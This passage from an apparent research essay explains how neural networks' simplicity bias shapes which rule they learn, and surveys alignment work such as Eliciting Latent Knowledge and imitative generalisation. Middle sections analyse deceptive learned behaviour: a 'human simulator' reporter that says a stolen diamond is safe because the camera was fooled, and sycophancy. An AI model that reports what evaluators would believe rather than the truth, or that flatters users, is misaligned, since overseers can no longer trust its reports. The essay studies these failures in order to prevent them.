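All the high-probability functions were simple, meaning that their lists of answers compressed well. Results were similar with other measures of simplicity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. Changing how the parameters were drawn made little difference.

The researchers also trained the network on some of the cases and tested it on the rest. It made more mistakes as the target function became more complex, and on random targets it did no better than guessing. One would expect this from the no-free-lunch theorems. A bias toward simple functions helps only if the targets are simple, so the argument still depends on its claims about the world and about people.

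### Gradient descent as a way of sampling

Developers train networks instead of choosing their parameters at random, so P(f) might be a poor guide to the networks they get. But if we draw random parameters repeatedly and discard every network that gets a training example wrong, each function that fits the examples appears among the remaining networks in proportion to P(f). The block learner followed the same Bayesian procedure when it deleted the rules that contradicted a label. Here the prior is P(f).

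Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training gives similar proportions. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The researchers trained a million networks, each from a different random start, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained each network until it got all 10,000 training images right, then recorded its answers on 100 other images. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label those 100 images counts as a different function. For comparison, they drew a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian procedure that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

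The same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the training results and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, compared with 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The researchers found broadly similar agreement on pictures of clothes, film reviews and radar data, and when they used several other optimizers.

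This suggests that most of the bias is already present in the parameter-function map before training starts. Wilson cites an even more direct test, in which Chiang and colleagues (2022) used no gradient descent. They guessed parameters at random until a network fit the examples, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Guessing is practical only for very small training sets because, as *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) notes, a random function matches n yes-or-no labels with probability 1/2ⁿ.

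Later work treats the Bayesian picture as an approximation. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strong version, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian distribution, "likely false for real-world neural networks". In the paper's weaker version, the architecture makes simple functions abundant, and the optimizer only has to select among low-error parameters without much bias. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that with sensible settings SGD ends up close to a modified Bayesian distribution that accounts for regions of parameter space that training can't easily reach.

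The remaining differences may be small on ordinary digits but large on other inputs. Li and colleagues' parenthesis models, for example, could differ widely on the disputed strings when only their starting weights changed. The digit experiment compared networks only on ordinary digits, so it could not have detected such a difference.

### Networks with stronger and weaker biases

Networks that favour simple functions also generalize well, but some other property might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias. They used a type of network whose simplicity bias weakens when its random starting weights come from a wider range. Their ten-layer network had a strong bias when the weights were drawn with a standard deviation of 1, and a weaker one when the standard deviation was 8.

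They used Boolean functions with seven inputs, trained each network from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 cases, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose uniformly among them did no better than chance. The strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets.

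The researchers estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. This wasn't enough to make the network likely to compute a simple function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. For every function of a given complexity, there are about 1,000 functions that are ten bits more complex. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the more complex group is about as probable in total as the simpler one. If the probability halves only with every two extra bits, ten bits divide it by 32, and the more complex group is about 32 times more probable in total. A network with such a bias will usually compute a complex function, even though each simple function is more probable than each complex one.

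This answers the argument from counting all functions equally in more detail than Belrose and Pope's parody did, because it gives the strength a bias needs to outweigh the count. Changing the starting weights could also affect training in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the bias perfectly. But an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), used the untrained networks' bias to predict how complex the functions found by training would be. The predictions captured the main trends for both networks and for several targets. It reports that widening the starting weights also made networks worse at classifying digits and photographs.

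However, the function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target. A bias strong enough to exclude complicated functions can also lead a network to choose one that is too simple. The 2023 version adds that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases "well beyond just simplicity".

### What a short description guarantees

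Wilson's position paper gives this view a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a rule has a description of K bits in a language chosen before anyone sees the data, and n training examples come independently from one source. Then, except with probability δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For instance, with 10,000 training examples and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, a 100-bit rule that makes no mistakes on those examples has an error of at most about 6% on new cases. For a 1,000-bit rule, the limit is about 19%. The formula doesn't depend on how many other rules the network could have represented, so a huge network can have a strong guarantee if the function it has learned compresses well.

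Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who used this approach to show with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of images in a standard test. Larger networks can take up less storage than smaller ones after training and compression. Wilson also notes that transformers trained on images can learn to treat shifted patterns more consistently than convolutional networks do, even though designers build that regularity into convolutional networks. This is a good example for the view because the transformers learned a regularity that people also thought important.

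The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to how Wilson, Mingard and others use the word "simplicity". Theorems in classical learning theory show that a learner generalizes reliably if it chooses from a sufficiently limited class of rules. These theorems apply equally to a limited class of complicated rules, so they don't favour simple rules. In the newer explanations, a network instead picks a simple rule from a vast class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that justifies trusting an individual rule because it is simple, and they argue that the familiar name "Occam's razor" hides a substantial assumption.

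Wilson's formula looks like such a theorem, but they reply that bounds of this kind are useful only when the rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the problem. A complicated rule would get the same guarantee if the language had given it a short name in advance.

They then consider how someone might defend the assumption. They argue that saying the world is simple doesn't explain much if the evidence for this is the networks' success. Another possibility is that datasets are simple partly because people select and organize them. Simplicity may also help in some fields and not in others. They cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who argue that the usual bias suits image classification but not tables of data.

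The objection refutes the claim that simplicity alone explains generalization. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a network will keep working, because a long record of success on photographs is a good reason to expect success on similar ones. The suggestion about datasets supports the view that a simplicity bias favours the intended rule, since people who collect and label data by their own categories tend to produce data in which those categories are the simple pattern.

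### From success on new cases to the intended rule

All of this evidence concerns new cases of the same kind as the training cases. The 100 digits came from the same collection as the 10,000 training digits. The 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues assumes that training and test cases come independently from one distribution, and so does Wilson's guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this assumption substantial but don't pursue it, because the puzzle they discuss doesn't depend on it. But the assumption matters for whether a network has learned the intended rule, because rival rules often give different answers only on cases that the training source rarely or never supplies.

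Suppose the earlier block sorter had 10,000 training examples, all from shipments without red cubes. Both "red" and "red and ball" fit every label, and both have very short descriptions. If each takes ten bits, Wilson's formula bounds the error of both rules at about 2% on similar shipments. This guarantee is correct, since neither rule makes any mistakes on those shipments, but it no longer applies once red cubes arrive.

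The experiments with Boolean functions do not fully avoid this problem. The network did have to choose between rivals, because the functions that fit the 64 training cases disagree about the other 64, and it chose well when the target was simple. But random selection of the training cases had already removed most of the simple rivals. Suppose two of the seven inputs stand for colour and shape. "Red" and "red and ball" then disagree on the red cubes, which make up 32 of the 128 cases. The chance that 64 cases picked at random include no red cube is less than one in a hundred billion. If a teacher's examples leave out red cubes, however, even labels on all 96 of the other cases won't separate the two rules.

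The network's bias alone then determines which rule it learns. The hopeful view is right in this case only if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits, not just a simple one. "Red and ball" is simple too, but a network biased toward "red" will miss it. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and argues that simple solutions to hard problems deserve suspicion even when they succeed on held-out data, because they probably rely on superficial features that won't be reliable elsewhere.

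A defender could answer that teachers choose examples to rule out wrong guesses. Someone who means "red and ball" can see that "red" is the obvious guess, and will show a red cube and say that it doesn't count. People often do this for one another, and it would make a shared preference for simplicity very useful. It works with a network only if the teacher can tell which rule will be simplest for the network and can supply the example that rules it out.

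## The case that simplicity favours a substitute for the intended rule

The rule people intend often has many exceptions. Suppose a company trains an assistant on its staff's past decisions about requests for customers' home addresses. The staff refused nearly all of them but approved a few from an ambulance crew, a police officer with a warrant and the executor of a dead customer's will. The intended rule has to cover these exceptions and others that haven't come up yet. "Refuse every request" is much shorter and almost always gives the same answer, so a learner with a simplicity bias may learn it as a substitute.

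Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this is a general problem for teaching AI systems human values. They imagine developers who write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and whose training data reflect these so well that only the intended behaviour gives the lowest possible error. Even then, they argue, training could produce a simpler heuristic that complies in most cases. This goes further than Yudkowsky's argument, in which the labels fit several rules equally well, because the learner may end up with a simpler rule even when the intended one fits the labels best.

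### The trade-off in bits

A learner that allows for errors, unlike the block learner, can use rules that give probabilities instead of definite answers. An example that contradicts a rule then counts against it without eliminating it.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out how much it counts by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for N cases that they can already see, using as few bits as possible. You first send a rule, which costs its description length. You then send the labels in a code based on the rule's predictions, in which a label that the rule gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. Over N examples this comes to N times the average cost of a label. Part of that average reflects randomness in the labels that no rule could predict, and since it is the same for every rule, it drops out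 of the comparison. What remains is

total cost = description length + N × excess cost per example.

The ideal learner picks the rule that takes the fewest bits in total. This is also a Bayesian calculation, because a rule that takes C bits in total gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᶜ.

Suppose that one request in 500 is an exception, and that the substitute gives "refuse" a probability of 99.8% every time. Encoding a refusal then takes log₂(1/0.998), or about 0.003 bits, and encoding an approval takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits, for an average of about 0.02 bits per example. If the substitute takes 50 bits to describe, its total for N examples is 50 + 0.02N bits. If the intended rule takes 250 bits to describe and predicts every label, its total stays at 250 bits. The two totals are equal when 0.02N = 200, so the learner switches from the substitute to the intended rule at N = 10,000. The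 substitute's total is 70 bits with 1,000 examples and 1,050 bits with 50,000.

Ten thousand requests include about 20 exceptions. Specifying which 20 takes about 205 bits, roughly the extra length of the intended rule over "refuse every request". With fewer than ten thousand requests, listing the exceptions takes fewer bits than encoding what they have in common. A network can therefore get every training label right by learning "refuse every request" plus a list of special cases, and it will then refuse the next ambulance crew.

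The switch comes later when exceptions are rarer. If only one request in 5,000 is an exception, the substitute loses about 0.0027 bits per example and the switch comes at about 73,000 examples. The company can make the switch happen sooner by adding exceptions to the training set. If exceptions make up a tenth of the examples, the substitute loses about 0.47 bits per example and the switch comes at about 430 examples.

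If no training example distinguishes the two rules, the substitute fits the data as well as the intended rule does. For every N, the totals are 50 bits for the substitute and 250 for the intended rule, so the learner never switches to the intended rule. A million more ordinary requests would leave the gap at 200 bits. The block sorter that never saw a red cube was in this situation.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mainly address the less hopeless case, where the distinguishing examples are present but too few. Their argument is sound as far as it goes, and Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits changed rules much as the formula predicts. But the argument depends on quantities that nobody has measured for human values, and the 50 and 250 bits above are invented. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say only that it is reasonable to expect shortcuts in a complex specification,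 which seems right. But the intended rule would fairly quickly replace a shortcut that saves few bits or often gives wrong answers in training.

### The trade-off in a neural network

Nobody writes out a network's rule in a code, so it isn't obvious what its description length would be. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces description length with a property of the network's parameters.

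Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. A low-loss setting of the parameters has nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of its own. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region they fill shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a measure of a trained network's complexity. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the parameters to the tighter tolerance takes λ more bits.

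Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two parameters. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within the tolerance form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero along the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, and tiny over a wide area around them. Halving ε leaves 84% of the area, so λ = 1/4. In simpler statistical models λ is always half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be far lower, because many changes to the parameters make no difference to the output. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that a rough setting of the parameters is good enough.

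Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to description length. With n examples, differences in loss much smaller than 1/n don't matter, so the parameters need only be specified precisely enough to fix the loss to within about 1/n. The region of parameters that meets this tolerance has a volume of roughly n^−λ, and specifying it takes a code of length about λ log n. They prove that such a code exists. They also compressed language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with a higher estimated λ tended to be less compressible.

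Now compare two solutions, a simple one u and a more accurate but more complex one v. A Bayesian learner weighs the region around each by adding up exp(−n × loss) over its settings, multiplied by their prior probability. When n is large, minus the logarithm of this weight is approximately

n × loss + λ log n.

Write Δλ for λ(v) − λ(u), the extra complexity of v, and −Δℓ for the extra loss of u. Subtracting one expression from the other gives the log-odds in favour of the simple solution, Δλ log n − n(−Δℓ). This is positive, and the learner prefers the simple solution, as long as

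n / log n < Δλ / (−Δℓ).

If Δλ = 10 and −Δℓ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000. With natural logarithms, n / log n reaches 1,000 at about n = 9,100, since the logarithm of 9,100 is about 9.1. At 5,000 examples, u gains 10 × 8.5 = 85 from its simplicity and loses 50 from its worse fit, so u is ahead. At 20,000 examples, u gains 99 and loses 200, so v is ahead.

If no examples distinguish the two solutions, −Δℓ is zero and the learner prefers the simple one for any n. This preference strengthens with more data, because the odds in favour of the simple solution are proportional to n^Δλ. With Δλ = 10, ten times as much data of the same kind multiplies those odds by ten billion. The gap stayed at 200 bits in the calculation with fixed description lengths, but here it widens as n rises because the complex solution's parameters need more additional precision than the simple solution's.

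The formula is an approximation for large n. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one source and that the smaller terms left out for u and v cancel. It also compares only two solutions, though a third might beat both.

A bigger problem is that the formula describes a Bayesian learner, which gradient descent only approximates. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suppose that, at each step, gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner that has seen some number of examples, and that this number rises during training. Training would then favour the simple solution at first and the accurate one later, and might stop before the switch.

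*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), reports a sequence of this kind. The researchers gave small transformers strings of worked examples, each generated by a hidden set of eight numbers. A network could estimate the eight numbers by a general method that works for any set, or it could memorise the sets used in training and pick the best match. When training used an intermediate number of sets, the networks first approached the general method, then moved to memorising, which was more accurate on the training distribution. Estimates of λ were lower for the general method, as the theory predicts.

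This is decent evidence for the trade-off, but it doesn't show that the simple solution is the dangerous one. The simple solution here worked on new sets of numbers, and further training made the networks worse at those. Lau and colleagues also found that an image classifier had a lower λ and a higher test accuracy when they trained it with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum. So the optimizer's settings, which the formula leaves out, affect how strongly training favours simplicity, and in this case the simpler networks performed better.

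Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell whether training has ended at a substitute without a better theory of how data shape what a network learns. They do not predict that it usually will. They add that the risk may continue after training, because developers often shrink a finished model to run on a phone or a robot, giving up some accuracy for lower complexity. In the address example, the shrunken model might lose its handling of rare exceptions first.

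### Learning the labeller instead of the rule

More examples help rule out a substitute that is too simple to fit them, but the people who label the examples make mistakes. If those mistakes are predictable, a learner with enough examples can fit the labels best by modelling the labeller, including the mistakes.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose forecasts look good. But some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The predictor presumably has to represent the tampering internally to forecast that picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues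 therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge. It could become a *direct translator*, which puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which computes what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. They differ when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

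If the labels are perfect, both reporters have the same loss and the inductive bias decides between them. If the labellers make a mistake that the human simulator can predict, the simulator matches the label and the direct translator does not, so the simulator has the lower loss. Random errors don't have this effect, because neither reporter can predict them.

The formula in bits can include this. Suppose the company's staff sometimes approve requests backed by forged warrants, and the intended rule loses 0.001 bits per example because of these mistakes. The substitute now loses 0.021 bits per example. A model of what the staff would decide takes 1,250 bits to describe and loses nothing.

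| Rule | Total cost at N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | 71 | 2,150 | 210,050 |
| Intended rule | 251 | 350 | 10,250 |
| Model of the staff | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

Simplicity favours the intended rule only between 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples. Marty and colleagues describe a similar window in a setting without labelling mistakes. There, too little data favours a crude shortcut, and too much favours a complicated predictor that uses clues about where each example came from. That predictor is the most accurate on the training sources but can fail on a new one.

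There may also be no window in which the intended rule is favoured. If describing the intended rule together with the staff's mistakes took only ten more bits than describing the rule alone, the model of the staff would start to give a shorter total description than the intended rule at 10,000 examples, just when the intended rule overtakes the substitute. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, may be a mistake of this kind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simple heuristic that greatly reduces loss when the people giving feedback like agreement.

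Even with perfect labels, it isn't clear which reporter a simplicity bias favours. Christiano and colleagues first suggest that the direct translator should be simpler, because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But the simulator's length depends only on how people reason, while the translator's also depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor works with atoms, the translator needs a long account of which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, and this account could keep growing as predictors become more detailed.

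### Work on the problem since 2021

Christiano and colleagues were more optimistic about labelling mistakes than about the inductive bias. They suggested penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, training an AI critic to point out possible errors in a judgement, and rechecking or discarding the few labels that most influence the result. The label accuracy needed depends on how quickly the reporter learns. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough.

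The Alignment Research Center had no method that reliably favours the direct translator, and in early 2022 it offered prizes for one. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One idea was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator answers identically whenever two situations look the same on camera. But a simulator could vary its answers arbitrarily by using that state as a source of random numbers. The center wanted methods that work in the worst case, and several of its counterexamples assume that the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator. These counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail, but not that it usually would.

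*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about agents that get the best possible score from their evaluator under every change in their environment. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent gives the answers the evaluator would believe rather than honest ones. This is like the right-hand column of the table, where the intended rule has already lost to the substitute. A system trained on limited data, however, might never learn the mistakes.

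Their other main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that is indifferent between all agents with the best score may then produce one that simulates the evaluator, so perfect feedback in training cannot guarantee honesty by itself. But a method with an inductive bias is not indifferent, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method whose bias favours the honest agent. Friedl and colleagues don't offer such a method. They also assume that the people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the difficulty about atoms and diamonds.

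As a remedy, Harris and colleagues told the model during training how unreliable each piece of feedback was. In one test, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was correct, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt stated how strongly the evaluator favoured agreement. The researchers then tested the model with a prompt describing an evaluator without this bias, a description it had never seen in training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs failed to improve, and the method requires developers to know how their feedback goes wrong.

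### How prior knowledge changes the lengths

A learning algorithm may contain prior knowledge of the task, and Marty and colleagues note that this knowledge changes how many bits a rule takes. This is the best reply to the argument from exceptions. The exceptions about addresses look like an arbitrary list to a learner that knows nothing about ambulances or courts, but a learner that already has the concepts of an emergency and a legal right could cover them with "refuse unless there is an emergency or a legal right to know".

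Suppose this shortens the intended rule from 250 bits to 60. The substitute's advantage falls to 10 bits, and the learner switches to the intended rule after 500 examples instead of 10,000. If there are no distinguishing examples, however, the learner still prefers the substitute at every N. To change that, the intended rule would have to become shorter than the substitute.

Pretraining is the obvious source of such knowledge, and some evidence suggests it can help. Harris and colleagues point to experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes without seeing the right answers, though they copied others. They corrected mistakes more reliably after extra training on unlabelled material related to the task, which suggests that familiarity with a subject makes the correct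 rule easier to find than the teacher's errors.

The same knowledge can shorten the model of the labeller. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already needs a good model of people, and a reporter could reuse that model instead of learning its own. If the model of the staff shrinks from 1,250 bits to 260 while the intended rule shrinks to 60, the learner favours the intended rule between 500 and 200,000 examples. It would reach the intended rule much sooner but also abandon it sooner.

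## The case that the missing bias can be supplied

The arguments so far take the learner's bias as given, but some researchers hope to supply a better one. The learner might get it from human text, earlier tasks, its own design, or people who state it outright. It might also ask when it is in doubt, or a teacher might choose examples that suit its existing bias. Learning a bias from examples requires another bias, and this regress has to stop at one that no example supplied. Each proposal therefore leaves some choice open, but it can still help if that choice is easier to get right than the original one.

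### Human concepts from human text

The people who wrote a language model's pretraining text used the same concepts that teachers have in mind. If the model has picked up these concepts, a teacher's examples only have to indicate which one the teacher means. A 20-bit description can pick out one of about a million concepts (2²⁰). A well-chosen yes-or-no label eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so 20 labels can be enough. By the same reasoning, a learner that needs 10,000 bits to state the concept would need 10,000 labels.

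*Nothing from Something* (2026) tested how many examples a small language model needs to handle problems involving zero. After pretraining on filtered web text, the model exceeded 60% accuracy with 64 examples and 90% with 1,024. A model of the same size without pretraining also improved, but it consistently needed more examples.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures something close to the description length itself by looking for the shortest program that performs well on a task when the program can use a given model. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. With a model that had only been through pretraining, strong performance was possible but often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, less than a kilobyte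 was enough. So pretraining supplies much of the ability, but post-training greatly shortens the program needed to use it. Developers choose the examples for post-training, so the question of what examples convey arises again at that stage.

### Whether language models have answered Yudkowsky

Language models now handle the case that Yudkowsky used against Hibbard, which was tiny molecular smiley faces. When the AI researcher Alex Turner asked a model about them, it did not mistake them for what people want. Turner concluded that *Magical Categories* relied on a counting argument and was too pessimistic about inductive biases. *Magical Categories* also mocked the idea that a network trained on winning and losing chess games would produce winning moves, but networks now do this. The chess example is weaker evidence, because its labels come from the rules of chess and don't depend on anyone's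 wishes.

A critic replied to Turner that a model trained to get high scores from human raters would give the same answer about smileys, whatever it would do with the power to rearrange a galaxy. The question therefore can't distinguish a model that wants people to be happy from one that produces whatever raters like. But in making this reply, the critic concedes that a model has to know a good deal about smiles and happiness to predict what raters like. The essay had described the "real problem" as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", and networks have turned out to be much better at learning such boundaries than it led readers to expect.

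A similar dispute followed the release of GPT-4 in 2023. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Gillen) discusses whether researchers at MIRI should now think alignment is easier than they did before. He argues that engineers once had no usable way to tell a computer which outcomes are good, but now a very short program can describe an outcome to a language model and ask whether it is good. He does not claim that the researchers predicted advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

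Yudkowsky answered that it is hard to get something into an AI's preferences, but not into its predictions. He argued that better predictions help about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Another critic noted that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would also be very short. Barnett's side replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's concepts could be part of the system that makes the decisions. This difference is real, but it helps only if the system's decisions depend on the right concept.

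The two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett's side mostly meant the answers people give when asked, which a language model can predict. MIRI's side meant what people would want if they knew much more and had thought much longer, and nobody can check a model's answers against that.

The dispute also leaves unsolved a problem that came up with the model of the company's staff. Pretraining shortens the descriptions of unwanted concepts too. If it shortens the description of "people are happy" from 5,000 bits to 20, and that of "raters approve" from 4,997 bits to 17, a simplicity prior still makes "raters approve" eight times as probable. Yudkowsky argued years before GPT-4 that an AI dealing with people would naturally form a category of things humans approve of, and that this category would include bribes and deception.

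### A prior that people state

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the diamond-in-the-vault example, proposed in 2020 to take the prior from people. He started from the view that a network's prior is an accident of how engineers train it and isn't close to what a person would believe after seeing the same data. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version of the proposal in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, with an example about dog breeds.

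Suppose the available labellers know dogs but not breeds. They have a set D of labelled photos in which every husky stands on snow, and a set D* of unlabelled photos in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on D might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky".

1. A search proposes a background model Z, which here is a text explaining how to label photos. One candidate calls a husky a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another calls it any picture with a white lower half.
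2. People judge how plausible Z is in itself. This gives Prior(Z).
3. People look at one photo x from D at a time, take Z for granted, and judge how probable its label y is. This gives P(y | x, Z).
4. The search keeps the Z with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over all the photos in D. Call it Z*.
5. People use Z* to label a random sample of D*, and a network trained on those labels handles the rest of D*.

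Steps 2 and 3 need far more judgements than people can make, so networks learn to imitate the judgements. Nobody has to read all of D, because each judgement concerns either the text alone or a single photo.

The score in step 4 is a Bayesian update with a human prior. Suppose people find the wolf-like dog 1,000 times more plausible than the white lower half as the meaning of "husky". If both texts predict the labels equally well, the one about the dog scores higher however many photos there are. In step 5, people apply the rule from the snow photos to photos on grass, so the network only has to generalize from some photos in D* to others of the same kind. This is the best feature of the proposal, since networks do that reliably.

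One reader objected that the network imitating people in step 5 has a strange prior too. This matters much less when the network's training cases are a random sample of the cases it meets in use, but a random sample guarantees good performance only on average. Suppose a network sees N questions in training and 10N in use, and gives a disastrous answer to each with probability 1/(10N). It has a 90% chance of getting through training without a disaster and a 63% chance of causing at least one in use. Christiano accepts that such rare failures need a separate remedy.

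A more basic difficulty is deciding what form Z should take. Suppose the wolf-like description is a little vague, so people using it give the right label a probability of 95%, while people using the white-pixel rule give it 99%. Each husky photo then favours the white-pixel rule by a factor of 0.99/0.95. After 100 photos the combined factor is about 62, which the human prior of 1,000 to one still outweighs. After 200 photos it is about 3,800, which outweighs the prior. To stay ahead on large datasets, the sensible written description has to predict about as well as whatever a network could learn.

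Barnes doubts that text can do this efficiently. Writing down everything a vision model has learned about images would take an extremely long text, and it's even less clear how to explain protein folding to a labeller. AI assistants might help people use a Z the size of a library. Z could also be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Even a blind labeller could use that. But if a note mislabelled the snow detector as a husky detector, Z would fit D just as well, so people would have to notice from the network's wiring that ears and tails don't affect the answer.

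*notes on learning the prior* also treats how to represent background models as the central issue. Christiano later thought that Z would have to reflect the structure of the trained network itself. If so, the proposal depends on people understanding networks well enough to judge which ones are plausible. The proposal moves the open choice from the network's prior to the language in which people express their own.

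A more modest version of the idea already works on some tasks. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) turns people's general knowledge about a task, written in ordinary language, into a training signal. In tests on tasks such as classification and multiple-choice diagnosis, this improved a model's predictions even when the written knowledge was absent at test time, though the paper's analysis does not fully explain why. Someone has to supply that knowledge before training, so it can only help prevent mistakes that person has thought of.

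### A learner that asks

A person who saw the tank photos might ask whether the teacher meant tanks or sunny weather. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls for learners that can do the same. Such a classifier would detect that its photos show one kind of tank in only one kind of weather, and would ask the user for clarification only when necessary.

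Active learning offers a start. An active learner keeps every rule that still looks plausible and requests labels for cases on which those rules disagree. If the remaining rules are "red" and "red and ball", it asks about a red cube. In some settings, a learner that can ask for counterexamples to a rule needs exponentially fewer labels.

Yudkowsky points out that a learner could make many queries without making the right one. Suppose the tanks appear only in sunny photos and the learner has settled on brightness. To find how bright a picture has to be, it shows the user random fields of pixels of intermediate brightness. The user has no idea what is going on and correctly answers "not a tank" each time. The learner then uses these correct answers to refine its wrong rule, concluding that only very bright pictures show tanks.

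This happens because a learner needs different cases to find the edge of one rule than to find a second rule. To find the edge of "red", a block learner would ask about balls in various shades of orange. It would learn where red ends, but nothing about cubes. To ask about a red cube, the learner needs some reason to think shape might matter, which means already having "red and ball" among its candidates.

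Taylor and colleagues say this depends on having the right variables. A classifier that tracks its uncertainty could include a variable for how much light levels matter, and would then become unsure about a tank in unfamiliar weather without being told to. They say that finding such variables is quite difficult in practice. They also found that active learning methods usually assume either a very simple set of candidate rules or test cases from a source the learner has already seen. The second assumption could fail because of the classifier itself, for instance if an army began disguising its tanks to fool it.

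A learner with a rich set of candidate rules has the opposite problem of too many questions to ask. MIRI researchers have imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and doesn't ask whether people need brains until long after its programmers have lost interest. To choose questions worth a person's time, the learner needs a sense of what people are likely to care about, which is part of the bias that the questions were supposed to replace.

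Language models may have some of that sense from pretraining. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list several readings of a request with an answer for each. For example, if a passage mentions a woman's husband and son and the user asks, "What is his name?", the model should give both names and explain which is which. When a question had several valid answers, the reward was the share of those answers the model listed. When it had only one, the reward was the share of listed answers that were correct, which discouraged spurious readings.

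On ambiguous requests to search a database, the trained model found every valid answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 3.8% when the researchers only prompted the same model to look for ambiguity. On a second set of database questions, which it had not trained on, the trained model found every valid answer 49.1% of the time. It also treated some clear questions as ambiguous, and on clear questions about passages, only 40.7% of its listed answers were right on average. Saparina and Lapata, who cap the list at five, argue that extra readings are better than a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake. That seems right as long as the list stays short.

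This is progress on ambiguity that people recognize. The training needs questions with more than one recorded valid answer, which can come from annotators who disagreed. It is less clear that the method would reveal a rival rule that no annotator considered, since all the annotators of the tank photos, for example, would have written "tank".

### Examples chosen for a known learner

A teacher who knows the learner's bias can work around it instead of changing it. Machine teaching is the study of how to choose the smallest set of examples that leads a particular learner to the intended rule.

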